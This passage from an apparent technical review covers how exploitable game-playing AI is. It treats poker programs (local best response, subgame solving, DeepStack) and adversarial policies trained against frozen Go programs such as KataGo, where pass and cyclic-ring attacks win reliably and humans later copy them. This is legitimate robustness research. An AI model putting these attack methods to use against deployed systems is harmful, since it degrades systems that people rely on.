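$$\frac{1.64\times 5}{\sqrt{200\times 12\times 365\times 70}}\approx 0.00105 \text{ big blinds per hand}$$

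or about 1 mbb/g. An opponent with an average advantage of this size would still have about a one in 20 chance of being behind after 70 years.

Bowling and colleagues had a nearly perfect player, so they could compare earlier programs' losses to it with those programs' losses to a best response. Both columns are in mbb/g, and the match results have margins of error of about ±2.5.

| Program | Year | Loss to a best response | Loss to Cepheus |
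|---|---|---|---|
| Polaris | 2008 | 235 | 22 |
| Hyperborean | 2009 | 441 | 19 |
| Hyperborean | 2010 | 135 | 11 |
| Hyperborean | 2011 | 106 | 8 |
| CFR-BR | 2012 | 37 | 9 |
| Cepheus | 2014 | 0.986 | 0 |

Cepheus won less than a tenth of what a best response would have won from Polaris, because Cepheus plays its own policy regardless of the opponent's mistakes. Hyperborean 2009 did slightly better than its predecessors against Cepheus, so it would have looked like progress to anyone judging by matches, but its exploitability had risen sharply. Its developers had solved the game in separate fragments, which let them distinguish more hands but gave no guarantee about how the fragments fitted together.

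CFR-BR is especially relevant to whether training against adversaries helps. It used the same simplified game as Hyperborean 2011, but trained against a best response that could use every difference between hands in the real game. Its exploitability was 37 mbb/g, about a third of Hyperborean's, although it did no better against Cepheus. Training against an adversary removed much of the weakness without making the program noticeably stronger in ordinary play. However, this adversary was an exact best response, recomputed as the program changed, and computing one is infeasible in Go.

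### Local best response in no-limit hold'em

No-limit hold'em is much bigger because players can choose their bet sizes. The competition version, in which each player starts every hand with 200 big blinds, has more than 10^160 decision points, so an exact best response is out of the question. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, proposed a cheap substitute called local best response (LBR). LBR plays hands against the program and can look up what the program would do with any private cards, but it does not see the cards the program actually holds. It proceeds as follows:

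1. At the start of a hand, LBR treats all the hands the program could hold as equally likely, leaving out those that contain one of LBR's own cards.
2. Whenever the program acts, LBR multiplies the probability of each hand by the probability that the program would act this way with it. It then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one.
3. When it is LBR's turn, it calculates its chance of winning if both players check or call until the end. To do this it goes through every combination of public cards still to come.
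4. For each bet size on its list, it works out how often the program would fold, and its own chance of winning against the hands that would not fold.
5. It takes the action with the highest expected value, or folds if no action is worth more than zero.

Let *P* be the pot, *c* the amount LBR must add to call, and *w* its chance of winning. Then

$$U(\text{call}) = wP-(1-w)c$$

For a raise of *a* chips on top of the call,

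$$U(\text{raise } a) = fP+(1-f)\bigl[w'(P+a)-(1-w')(c+a)\bigr]$$

where *f* is the probability that the program folds and *w*′ is LBR's chance of winning if it doesn't.

For example, suppose the pot on the river holds 10 big blinds and the program bets another 10. Before the bet, the program was equally likely to hold a better or a worse hand than LBR. It bets with all of its better hands and a third of its worse ones, so after the bet it has the better hand 75% of the time. Calling is worth 0.25 × 20 − 0.75 × 10 = −2.5 big blinds to LBR. Now suppose the program would respond to a raise of 30 by folding all its worse hands and 80% of its better ones. It would then fold 85% of the time and win whenever it called, so raising is worth 0.85 × 20 − 0.15 × 40 = 11 big blinds, and LBR raises.

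LBR's winnings, like any attacker's, are only a lower bound on exploitability, and they may be far below the true value because LBR looks only one action ahead. Against a program that always calls, the best response is to wait for all the public cards and then go all in whenever it is more likely than not to win. This wins an average of 50 big blinds per hand. LBR goes all in as soon as it is ahead, which is often too early, and wins only 34. When Lisý and Bowling made it check and call in the first two rounds, it won 49.

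They ran LBR against two versions of Hyperborean and against Slumbot and Act1, which came second and third in the 2016 competition. The winner, Baby Tartanian8, was not tested. The table shows LBR's winnings in mbb/g, with 95% confidence margins between ±47 and ±152.

| What LBR could do | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot 2016 | Act1 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call only | 1,048 | 721 | 522 | 407 |
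| Also bet the size of the pot or go all in, last two rounds only | 4,040 | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 |
| Choose from 56 bet sizes, all rounds | 619 | 574 | 763 | 2,429 |
| Choose from 56 bet sizes, last two rounds only | 5,062 | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 |

Every program lost more than 3,000 mbb/g in at least one setting, over four times as much as it would have lost by always folding. Yet the top three programs of 2016 had finished within 24 mbb/g of one another in their matches. Slumbot beat Act1 head to head but lost more to LBR than Act1 did. The third row again shows how much betting early reduces LBR's winnings. With 56 bet sizes available from the start, LBR makes its opponents fold before they have put much money into the pot.

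These programs were not superhuman. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) reports that a similar program, Claudico, lost to a team of professionals by 91 mbb/g in 2015. Polaris, which played limit hold'em, is therefore a better parallel to KataGo, because it beat professionals even though its exploitability was more than 200 mbb/g. The no-limit results mainly show how little matches, even between the leading programs, can reveal about exploitability.

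### Where the losses came from

Like their limit predecessors, all four programs had solved a simplified version of the game, but no-limit hold'em required simplifying the betting too. The simplified version allows only a few bet sizes. When an opponent bets some other amount, the program treats it as one of those sizes, a step called translation.

Translation can make a program call with hands that are too weak. Suppose the pot holds 10 big blinds, the opponent bets 25, and the program treats this as a bet of 10. Calling a bet of 10 would bring the final pot to 30, so a hand would need to win a third of the time to break even. But the call actually costs 25 and brings the final pot to 60, so the hand must win about 42% of the time. The opponent can profit by making such bets with strong hands.

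Lisý and Bowling found that grouping cards caused more of the losses than translating bet sizes did. When LBR used only the bet sizes in the Hyperborean programs' own simplified games, the programs had nothing to translate but still lost 4,743 and 4,789 mbb/g. Allowing all 56 sizes added about 300 mbb/g to the 2013 version's losses and nothing to the 2014 version's. A program that groups two hands together must play them alike, even where one should call and the other should fold. LBR distinguishes every hand, so it can exploit these mistakes.

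Lisý and Bowling also tested Full Cards, a program that distinguishes every hand but uses only four actions (fold, call, bet the size of the pot and go all in). It played with 100 big blinds instead of 200, and its policy still filled almost two terabytes. Against an opponent limited to the same four actions, its exploitability was 90 mbb/g. When LBR could use other bet sizes, it won 2,403 mbb/g. A softer form of translation that picks at random between nearby sizes reduced this only to about 1,981. Bad translation can therefore cause large losses too, at least in a program with few bet sizes to translate into. Because memory was limited, developers had to choose between distinguishing more hands and including more bets.

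### Solving the rest of the hand during play

A program can avoid this choice by calculating part of its policy during the game. In *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, Brown and Sandholm (2017) start with a rough policy for the whole game, which they call a blueprint. When play reaches a particular situation, the program computes a more detailed policy for the rest of the hand, which they call a subgame.

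Unlike a Go program, a poker program can't analyse a position without knowing how the players reached it. Brown and Sandholm explain why with a small game. A coin lands heads or tails, and only player 1 sees it. Player 1 can then sell the coin or play on. Selling brings player 1 0.5 for heads and −0.5 for tails. If player 1 plays on, player 2 guesses the side, and player 1 loses 1 if the guess is right and wins 1 if it is wrong.

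Player 2's best policy is to guess heads 25% of the time. Player 1 then earns an average of 0.5 by playing on with heads and −0.5 with tails, the same as by selling, and averages zero overall. If heads sold for −0.5 and tails for 0.5 instead, player 2 should guess heads 75% of the time. The best way to guess therefore depends on what player 1 could have earned by selling, even though the guessing part of the game is the same in both cases.

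The simplest way to solve a subgame is to assume that the opponent has followed the blueprint so far. Suppose that in the blueprint, player 1 plays on 75% of the time with heads and 50% of the time with tails. When player 1 plays on, the coin is then heads 60% of the time, so player 2 always guesses heads. But player 1 can now sell whenever the coin is heads and play on whenever it is tails, earning 0.75 on average. Brown and Sandholm call this method unsafe. Safe methods add an option to the calculation that lets the opponent leave the subgame and take what a best response to the blueprint would have earned. Player 2's new policy must then work against every hand the opponent might have, and it can't be more exploitable than the blueprint.

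Exploitability was measured exactly in shortened versions of no-limit hold'em with few bet sizes. The table gives results in thousandths of a big blind per game (mbb/g) for the blueprint strategies with the finest grouping of hands.

| Policy | Small flop game | Large flop game | Turn game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint alone | 9.1 | 41.4 | 345.5 |
| Unsafe solving | 0.6 | 396.8 | 79.3 |
| Safe re-solving | 5.4 | 23.1 | 251.8 |
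| Safe re-solving with added estimates | 1.7 | 8.8 | 70.7 |

Unsafe solving often worked well, but in the large flop game it made the policy almost ten times as exploitable. A developer who had tried it only on the other two games would have missed this. The method in the last row estimates what the opponent could earn if both sides played well. It lacks the strict guarantee, but in these games it did much better than the method that has it.

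In a second experiment, the opponent could bet half, three quarters or all of the pot, but the program's simplified game left out the three-quarter bet. With a leading translation method for handling unfamiliar bets, this one gap left the program heavily exploitable, at 1,465 mbb/g. Exploitability fell to 119 mbb/g when the program instead solved a new subgame each time the opponent made the missing bet, a method Brown and Sandholm call nested subgame solving.

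Brown and Sandholm used these techniques in Libratus, which in January 2017 beat four leading specialists in no-limit hold'em by 147 mbb/g over 120,000 hands. They measured the techniques' exploitability in the small games but did not report a figure for Libratus.

### DeepStack and a failed attack

Moravčík and colleagues took the idea further in their program DeepStack, which has no blueprint and solves a new subgame before every decision. It keeps two lists. One gives the probability that DeepStack would hold each possible hand, given how it has played. The other gives an upper limit on how much the opponent could expect to win with each hand. DeepStack looks ahead to about the end of the current betting round and uses neural networks to estimate what happens after that.

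Each calculation starts from the actual cards and bets, so DeepStack never has to translate a bet. The researchers trained the main networks on about 11 million randomly generated poker situations, rather than on positions from DeepStack's own games, as AlphaZero-style training would. They deliberately included combinations of hands that good players would rarely produce.

If the network's error is below ε and DeepStack runs *T* rounds of CFR for each decision, its exploitability is less than

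$$k_1\epsilon+\frac{k_2}{\sqrt{T}}$$

where *k*₁ and *k*₂ are constants that depend on the game. The guarantee requires DeepStack to consider every legal bet, however. To play at human speed it considers only folding, calling, going all in and two or three other bets. Moravčík and colleagues acknowledge that this voids the theorem, so the theorem says nothing definite about the program that actually played.

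DeepStack played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals and won by 486 mbb/g after adjustment for luck. LBR failed to beat DeepStack in any setting. The table shows LBR's results against DeepStack and Full Cards in mbb/g, with losses for LBR as negative numbers.

| What LBR could do | Against Full Cards | Against DeepStack |
|---|---|---|
| Fold or call only | −424 | −428 |
| Also bet the size of the pot or go all in, last two rounds only | −536 | −383 |
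| Choose from 56 bet sizes, last two rounds only | 2,403 | −775 |
| Choose from 56 bet sizes after the flop, then fold or call | 1,008 | −602 |

The first two rows show that an attack can fail even when a program is exploitable. LBR lost about as badly to Full Cards as to DeepStack, although Full Cards has a very large weakness that other bet sizes expose. In the second row, LBR had the same four actions as Full Cards and lost 536 mbb/g, but a full best response with those actions would have won 90 mbb/g.

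In the last two rows, DeepStack withstood the bets that defeated Full Cards, which is good evidence that it lacks the particular faults LBR exploits in older programs. The result does not set an upper limit on DeepStack's exploitability, because an attacker that plans several actions ahead might still find a weakness. Moravčík and colleagues likewise say that the tests do not prove DeepStack flawless, but that finding any flaws would take a more sophisticated search.

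### Programs since DeepStack

The annual competition ended in 2018, with Slumbot as its last champion. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) offers a stronger opponent for testing new programs, GTO Wizard AI. This commercial program learned by self-play over hundreds of millions of hands and, like DeepStack, computes its policy during play. In a 2022 match, it beat Slumbot by 19.4 ± 4.1 big blinds per 100 hands over 150,000 hands. This is 194 mbb/g, almost four times the 50 mbb/g that strong professionals typically win.

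The match shows that GTO Wizard AI is much stronger than Slumbot, but reveals little about how exploitable either program is. LBR won 4,020 mbb/g from the 2016 version of Slumbot, about 20 times as much as GTO Wizard AI won from the later version. The comparison is rough because the two versions may differ, but it fits the pattern in limit hold'em, where Cepheus won only a small part of what a best response could have won.

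Provost and colleagues recognise this limit of their benchmark. They distinguish actions that lose money even against a perfect opponent from actions that are reasonable in themselves but that a player chooses too often or too rarely. GTO Wizard AI does not adapt to its opponents, so only the first kind of mistake loses money against it.

The best large language model (a general-purpose AI system trained mainly on text) in the benchmark lost 160 mbb/g to GTO Wizard AI. In *PokerSkill*, Li, Wang and Huang (2026) gave such models detailed rules written by expert players. Three models then lost between 57 and 87 mbb/g, less than Slumbot had lost to the same opponent. But Provost and colleagues suspect that the models they tested are highly exploitable, because these models vary their play too little and so reveal which cards they hold. The results in *PokerSkill* also come from matches, so they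 cannot show whether the expert rules correct this weakness.

Provost and colleagues write that GTO Wizard AI plays with "close to zero exploitability", but they report no measurement. There seems to be no published exploitability figure for it or for any comparable current program in full no-limit hold'em. LBR requires the program's action probabilities for every hand it might hold, and ordinary match play reveals only the actions it takes. An outsider would therefore have to look for weaknesses by playing against it.

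## Trained attackers against Go programs

Nobody can compute a best response to a Go program, and local best response (LBR) works only in poker. Researchers therefore look for weaknesses in Go programs by training an attacker against one fixed victim. Fixing the victim's policy simplifies the task because only the attacker still has choices to make. The victim's replies become part of the environment, like the deal of the cards in poker, and reinforcement learning can then approximate the best response.

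### Attacks on simulated robots

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) used this approach against simulated robots that play simple contact sports. Other researchers had trained these victims by self-play against old versions of their opponents, for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps. In the game You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid blocker tries to stop a humanoid runner from reaching a finish line. Gleave and colleagues trained new blockers for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victims' training, and rewarded them only for winning.

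The blocker from the original self-play training won 47% of its games against the runner. The best adversary won 86% without ever standing up. It drops to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner falls over without being touched.

To find out why, the researchers blinded the runner by replacing its information about the blocker's position with a fixed value. The blind runner did worse against the ordinary blocker, which now won 78% of games, but it beat the adversary in 99% of games. The adversary therefore wins because of how the runner's network reacts to the adversary's posture, not by getting in the way. Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games, so strange behaviour alone is not enough.

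The attack worked less well in other sports. In humanoid sumo, a player who falls loses, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games against two others, fewer than the best ordinary opponents won. It did poorly against four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues suggest that an adversary can influence a victim more when the victim observes more details of the adversary's body. In sumo, 24 numbers describe the position of a humanoid's joints, compared with 15 for a four-legged robot.

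Training the runner further against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. But when Gleave and colleagues repeated the attack on the retrained runner, they found new adversaries that won at least as often as the first had, this time by lying where the runner would trip over them.

These victims were weak by human standards and acted without looking ahead. Wang and colleagues add that in such environments an adversary can often win by causing only small changes in the victim's actions. It was therefore unclear whether the method would work against a program that plays as well as the best humans and searches before every move.

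### A learned best response to AlphaZero

Timbers and colleagues developed approximate best response, a method that can attack such programs. It uses AlphaZero's training loop, but trains the attacker against a fixed victim. When the search reaches a position where the victim is to move, it uses the victim's policy to choose the move. In poker, the attacker also calculates the probability of each hand the victim could hold, as LBR does, and samples one according to those probabilities. Unlike LBR, it learns its value estimates and looks more than one action ahead.

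Timbers and colleagues first tested the method in seven games small enough to compute an exact best response. Against approximate equilibrium policies, it won 95% to 99.9% as much as the exact best response would have.

The attacker did less well in a large game, winning 1,259 mbb/g against a reconstruction of the 2016 version of Slumbot. That is more than the 763 mbb/g that LBR won when it could bet in every round, but less than a third of the 4,020 mbb/g it won when Lisý and Bowling let it bet only in the last two rounds. A learned attacker can therefore find a real weakness and still miss most of what could be won from a program.

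In the 2022 version of their paper, Timbers and colleagues attack AlphaZero only in Go, though they also discuss chess as an example. They trained two AlphaZero agents as victims, one that learned to predict the final result of the game, as the original AlphaZero does, and one that learned from its own evaluations 25 steps later. The second was the better player and won about 77% of the games between them. When both victims used 800 simulations per move, the attacker won roughly 20% of its games against the weaker one and 40% against the stronger one. The stronger victim was more exploitable, as was the winner of the match between Rockhopper and Hyperborean in limit hold'em.

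The attacker did much better when training began with an easy opponent. Timbers and colleagues started it against AlphaZero with one simulation per move, then raised the number in steps to 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800. They report a win rate of around 90% with this curriculum. Wang and colleagues interpret the same results as a 90% win rate against AlphaZero without search and 65% against AlphaZero with 800 simulations. On either reading, the earlier win rates of 20% and 40% depended as much on the attacker's training as on the victims.

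This still did not settle whether a superhuman program was vulnerable. Nobody had tested this copy of AlphaZero against people. Wang and colleagues estimate from its results against other programs that, with 800 simulations, its strength was between that of the world's top 300 players and slightly above the best human. Timbers and colleagues also report how often the attacker won but not how it won, which matters in Go because an attacker may win through the way a computer scores the final board, without outplaying its opponent in any way a human player would recognise.

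### How the attack on KataGo works

Wang and colleagues attacked the strongest KataGo network with a reliable rating at the time. They kept it frozen throughout, so it could not learn from its losses. The adversary could only place stones or pass, as in ordinary play, but during its search it could query KataGo's network to see which moves KataGo would make in any position.

They adapted KataGo's own training method in four ways:

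1. The adversary plays against the frozen victim and not against a copy of itself. Wang and colleagues call this victim-play.
2. Training uses only the turns on which the adversary moved. If it also used KataGo's turns, the adversary would learn to imitate KataGo instead of learning to beat it.
3. In the adversary's search, KataGo's policy network chooses KataGo's replies.
4. The victim becomes stronger in stages as the adversary's win rate rises.

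The third change lets the adversary plan around KataGo's mistakes. When it is the adversary's turn, the search picks a move by the formula given earlier. When it is KataGo's turn, the search draws a reply at random from the probabilities in KataGo's policy network. The average values include only positions where the adversary is to move and finished games. If each possible reply *r* has probability *p*(*r*) and leads to a position worth *V*(*r*) to the adversary, then with enough samples the value of setting a trap approaches

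$$V(\text{trap})=\sum_r p(r)\,V(r)$$

Suppose KataGo has two possible replies to a trap. One wins the game for KataGo, which scores −1 for the adversary, and the other loses it, which scores +1. An ordinary search assumes good play from both sides, so once it finds the winning reply, it will value the trap at close to −1 and avoid it. But if KataGo's network plays that reply only 2% of the time, the trap's expected value is 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96, and the adversary should set it.

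This model of KataGo is accurate only when KataGo plays without search. Wang and colleagues also built a version that runs KataGo's full search at each of its turns in the adversary's tree, which predicts KataGo better but needs far more computation. If the adversary examines 600 positions per move and KataGo uses 4,096 visits, the adversary may need about 2.5 million evaluations for a single move. The researchers therefore trained with the simpler model and used the more accurate one only in some tests.

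Wang and colleagues started the adversary's network with random weights because they had ruled out access to KataGo's weights and thought a random start would encourage the adversary to look for weaknesses instead of becoming a better Go player. But a random player loses almost every game against a strong program, so it can learn almost nothing from the results alone. KataGo's extra training outputs, such as the forecast of who will own each point, helped because they provide information even from a lost game.

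Wang and colleagues used a curriculum that trained the adversary against increasingly strong versions of KataGo. KataGo's developers publish networks from every stage of its training, so the adversary could start against an early, weak one. It moved to a later network when it won more than half its games. For the main attack, it went through 10 older networks before reaching the newest. Wang and colleagues then gradually increased KataGo's search, up to 131,072 visits per move, and required a 75% win rate to advance from most of these stages.

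The adversary is small. Evaluating one position with its network takes about a fiftieth of the arithmetic that KataGo's needs.

### The pass attack

The first successful adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. Its training took the equivalent of about 20 days on a single V100, a data-centre graphics chip. This is 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo, which Wang and colleagues estimate at no less than 15,881 V100 days.

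The adversary secures one corner of the board and lets KataGo take the rest. It then places a few stones inside KataGo's area, where a human would consider them dead, and passes. KataGo also passes, which ends the game. The computer rules don't remove the adversary's scattered stones, so the empty regions they touch, which make up most of KataGo's area, count for neither player. The adversary wins because its corner still counts.

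KataGo could have removed those stones by playing on. In a sample of 250 games, it passed and lost 247 times, and it won the three games in which it did not pass. After its last move, its value network always gave it a better than 99.5% chance of winning, and its predicted winning margin averaged about 135 points, but it was one pass away from losing by an average of 86 points.

*Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* reports that some Go players did not accept this as a real weakness. KataGo would have won easily under human scoring. One explanation was that KataGo had passed to be polite, as a human would with such a lead.

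Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo lost under the rules it was playing by. Its network receives the rules as part of its input, and it trained under these rules more often than any other set. KataGo has settings that make it pass in a more human way, but they were switched off. This answers the point about politeness, but the objection still limits what the pass attack shows. The mistake concerns when to end the game, and KataGo's judgement of the fighting on the board may have been sound.

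The attack also fails when KataGo uses even a little search. With 8 visits per move, KataGo lost 15% of games to the standard adversary and 88% to one that modelled its search accurately. With 16 visits, its loss rate against the more accurate adversary fell to 8%. The first version of *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* (Wang et al., 2022) had reported wins in more than 80% of games against KataGo with enough search to be nearly superhuman. The lower figures are the better guide because they come from a later round of tests with settings closer to those of real matches.

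Some KataGo networks passed too early even against untrained opponents. An older network, from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, played without search and lost every game to a program that placed stones at random. The newest network did better against random play, but as Black it lost 45% of its games to a program that made random moves as close as possible to the edge. With four or more search visits per move, it nearly always beat these simple attackers.

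Wang and colleagues answered the objection more convincingly by blocking the pass attack and trying again. They changed KataGo's code so that it could pass only when it had no legal moves left outside its own completely safe territory. The patched program was about as strong as the original, winning 46% of games against it both without search and with 2,048 visits. The pass adversary lost all 1,600 games against the patched program. Training a new adversary against the patched program then produced the cyclic attack.

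### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues describe one game in detail. KataGo had the patch, played Black and used 1,600 visits per move.

1. In the opening, the adversary plays poor moves. Before move 10, KataGo already estimates its chance of winning at more than 90%, and a strong human in its place would also be well ahead.
2. At move 20, the adversary starts to build a small group in one quarter of the board. By normal standards the group is dead. Elsewhere, the adversary mostly plays close to the edge, which leaves the centre to KataGo.
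3. KataGo surrounds the small group, and its surrounding stones link up into a ring.
4. From move 74, the adversary begins to use the supposedly dead stones in an encirclement of its own. Over more than 100 moves it gradually closes in on the ring from the outside. KataGo often plays elsewhere, perhaps because it is so strong in this part of the board that a reply seems unnecessary.
5. At move 189, the adversary closes the trap. Until then KataGo could have saved the ring and won by a huge margin. Wang and colleagues think that even someone who had played Go for a few months might have found a saving move.
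6. The game continues for another 109 moves, but KataGo has no way to recover.

The adversary's play depends entirely on capturing the ring, because it gives up most of the board in the attempt. *Cyclic attack*, FAR AI's collection of game records, includes 20 wins for the adversary, all but two by more than 100 points, and four losses, by between 127.5 and 282.5 points.

The table shows how often the adversary won, always with 600 visits of its own.

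| KataGo's visits per move | Wins against patched KataGo | Wins against unpatched KataGo |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,048 of 1,048 (100%) | 1,000 of 1,000 (100%) |
| 4,096 | 1,007 of 1,052 (95.7%) | 973 of 1,000 (97.3%) |
| 1 million | – | 41 of 50 (82%) |
| 10 million | – | 36 of 50 (72%) |

The results for the unpatched program matter because the patch created a new weakness. In a position called a seki, two opposing groups share their last liberties, and whoever plays there first loses stones. The patched KataGo may be unable to pass, so it has to play there and loses its stones. In a separate experiment, an adversary that started from an early KataGo network learned to set up such positions. It consistently beat the patched program but lost to the original. The cyclic adversary beats both, so it does not rely on a fault that the researchers introduced.

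Training the cyclic adversary took about 2,223 V100 days, roughly 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. An attacker could have stopped much earlier, because the adversary already won 65% of its games against the patched program with 4,096 visits after using 4.7% of KataGo's training compute, and 94% after using 7.6%. The final version had played about one million games, less than 2% of KataGo's 57 million. Its share of compute was higher than its share of games because the victims at the end of the curriculum searched so extensively before each move.

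### How much search helps

More search makes KataGo harder to beat, but the last two rows of the table are based on only 50 games each. The 95% confidence interval for the 72% result is about 58% to 83%, so the apparent drop from 82% may be due to chance, but the fall from 97.3% at 4,096 visits is too large for that. To finish the games in a reasonable time, KataGo also split its ten million visits among 1,024 parallel search threads, which tends to make the search somewhat less effective than the same number of visits in a single thread.

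At this setting, KataGo examined about 17,000 times as many positions per move as the adversary. Such a search takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The adversary did best with 128 to 600 visits and gained nothing from more, so it does not win by calculating further ahead than KataGo.

The adversary's training history suggests how it learned to beat programs that use search. After about 220 million training steps, it consistently beat KataGo's newest network playing without search, but it did not yet win mainly with rings. It led KataGo to build a large group with few liberties, surrounded that group with kos and single stones that KataGo could capture, and took the whole group when KataGo failed to defend it. KataGo could usually save the group until the very last move. With 4,096 visits of search it did so, and the adversary won almost no games.

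From about 270 million steps, the adversary mostly attacked rings. It began to reliably beat KataGo with 4,096 visits only after about 500 million steps, when it had learned to set traps further in advance. Wang and colleagues measured this by counting the moves between KataGo's last chance to save the game and the capture. The more moves there are, the further ahead the search has to look to find the capture. The average was 6.4 moves in 25 games against KataGo with relatively little search, and 8.4 in 25 games against KataGo with ten million visits.

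The researchers also took ten positions in which KataGo had made the losing mistake with 1,600 visits, and tested it again with 500,000. It chose a winning move in eight of them. These positions came from games against an earlier version of the adversary, which had trained only against victims with up to 256 visits. Positions from the final adversary's wins against KataGo with one million visits were much harder. KataGo still chose a losing move in all five that the researchers tried with a billion visits. Five positions is a small sample, but a billion visits is about 100 times what programs typically use even in computer tournaments. More search corrects many of the mistakes, but an adversary that trains against more search learns to set traps that take more search to detect.

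A win by KataGo does not always mean that it recognised the danger. Wang and colleagues examined ten games that the adversary lost, and in all of them it had set up a ring or something very close to one. In four, the adversary could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn but played elsewhere, partly because it expected KataGo to play as it would without search. In the other six, KataGo broke out of the encirclement, but usually with moves that would also have been a routine way to finish a winning game.

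### Attacks on other Go programs

Wang and colleagues next ran the adversary, without further training, against two other superhuman programs. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). Leela Zero used up to 40,000 visits per move and ELF OpenGo used 80,000. With the same 80,000 visits, an older and weaker version of ELF OpenGo had won all 20 games against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30.

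The adversary won few games, so its true win rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 12% against Leela Zero and 1% to 8% against ELF OpenGo. But a beginner would normally expect to win no games against either program. The adversary was also at a serious disadvantage, because its search predicted KataGo's replies while its actual opponents kept making different ones. The low win rates may therefore mean that these programs are less vulnerable, or only that this adversary was badly prepared for them. Human results favour the second explanation, since an amateur on the research team learned the cyclic attack from the adversary's games and used it to beat both Leela Zero and KataGo.

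### A weakness in KataGo or a stronger opponent?

Wang and colleagues also put the cyclic adversary on the online server KGS for a month, where anyone could play it. After more than 2,300 games, it had a rank of around 17 kyu, a beginner's rank. (Kyu ranks run from about 30 for a complete newcomer down to 1, followed by the dan ranks of advanced players.) A player that was simply stronger than KataGo would not lose to a novice, so the adversary's wins over KataGo must come from something particular to KataGo and similar programs.

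One possible flaw in this argument is that the adversary's search modeled its human opponents as KataGo, and it might have played better with an accurate model of them. Wang and colleagues doubt this would have made much difference, because the adversary has trouble even with some other versions of KataGo, which resemble its training opponent far more than a person does.

The final adversary beats KataGo's newest network and a much older one, but it does not do well against a very early network, which is far weaker than both and which a stronger Go player would beat easily. In the games Wang and colleagues analysed, the early network made many unnecessary defensive moves when it was ahead, as human beginners do, and some of these happened to save the group under attack. It did not seem to evaluate the positions any better than the later networks did.

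### Limits of the method

These attacks show that a weakness exists and roughly how much computing power it took to find. Measured by win rate, exploitability is near its maximum. If a win counts +1 and a loss −1, and each side plays Black half the time, the value of perfect play cancels out, and a program that loses 97.3% of its games has an exploitability of at least 0.973 − 0.027 = 0.946. The highest possible value is 1, so the computing power an attacker needs is more informative than the win rate, as in the chess example.

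The win rates also don't measure how many other weaknesses KataGo has. Training optimises the adversary to win, so once it has one reliable method it is unlikely to develop another. The cyclic attack appeared only after the researchers had blocked the pass attack, and neither result helps predict what a third attempt would find.

It is even harder to say how common such weaknesses are in other games. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* cites two teams' discovery of different exploits in different programs as evidence that AlphaZero's approach is intrinsically vulnerable. But both teams attacked Go programs, so their results can't show whether the weaknesses come from the approach or from Go itself. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable and suggest testing strong programs in other games.

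Go has features that could help an attacker. A single capture can be worth more than 100 points, enough to reverse almost any lead, and a large board leaves room to prepare it. The cyclic adversary also trained on smaller boards, but it builds rings and wins only on boards of at least 12 × 12. Programs for games without such large, sudden reversals might be harder to exploit, but nobody can know without trying to attack them.

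Finally, KataGo could not learn during these experiments, so it repeated the same mistakes while the adversary played about a million games. This is realistic for a program that its developers have released and no longer update, but developers can also respond with further training. FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that such training made KataGo resistant to the original cyclic adversary, though not to new ones.

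## Human players against superhuman programs

A person can carry out the cyclic attack without computer help. Kellin Pelrine, the amateur on Wang and colleagues' team, learned it by studying the adversary's game records.

### Copying the cyclic attack

Pelrine's main test was against JBXKata005, a custom version of KataGo that someone outside the team ran on the Go server KGS. It was the strongest bot available on the server at the time. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games. With so few games, the 95% confidence interval for the win rate runs from 68% to almost 100%, but even top professionals normally can't beat programs of this strength.

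Pelrine then gave the bot handicaps of three, five and nine stones, and still won every time. A professional with a nine-stone handicap would be practically certain to beat any opponent, human or machine. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move.

Pelrine followed the adversary's plan in all these games. He used a small group as bait to draw the program into forming a ring, and he held enough of the rest of the board for capturing the ring to decide the game.

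In the game against KataGo with 100,000 visits, the small group was in place by move 36. By move 95, Pelrine had reached a position where KataGo's best move was to fill the gap in its ring. KataGo therefore erred by failing to defend the ring later, rather than by completing it. Pelrine had surrounded the ring by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210.

The attack does not need to be precise. In the nine-stone game, Pelrine's encirclement still had many gaps at move 141, and the bot could easily have saved its ring or captured important stones around it. It did neither and resigned at move 227. Wang and colleagues point out that this makes the weakness more serious than a single losing sequence of moves, because a person can understand the strategy and adapt it to a new game.

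Other people have since used cyclic attacks to beat KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt, a proprietary program from the Chinese company Tencent. These wins show that all five programs share the weakness, but not how often a person can exploit it. They also show that someone can learn the attack by playing against an open-source program and then use it on a proprietary one.

### Copying attacks on hardened versions

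KataGo's developers responded by adding cyclic positions to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained new adversaries against the resulting networks. Pelrine tried to copy three of the new attacks in games against the strongest KataGo network of December 2023. *Positional adversarial training*, a collection of annotated games from the same project, describes these attempts.

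| Attack | KataGo's visits in Pelrine's win | Failed attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gift attack | 1 | Some at 1 visit, several at 256 and 512 |
| Cyclic attack with a double cut inside the ring | 512 | More than 20 |
| Cyclic attack with a bigger ring | 4,096 | 2 |

In the gift attack, which does not use a ring, the attacker arranges stones so that KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two of its stones. KataGo then needs to capture one stone back, but the rules forbid this because it would recreate an earlier board position. As a result, a group that KataGo had killed comes back to life. Pelrine prepared three places for such a gift, received two gifts, and won when KataGo resigned at move 223.

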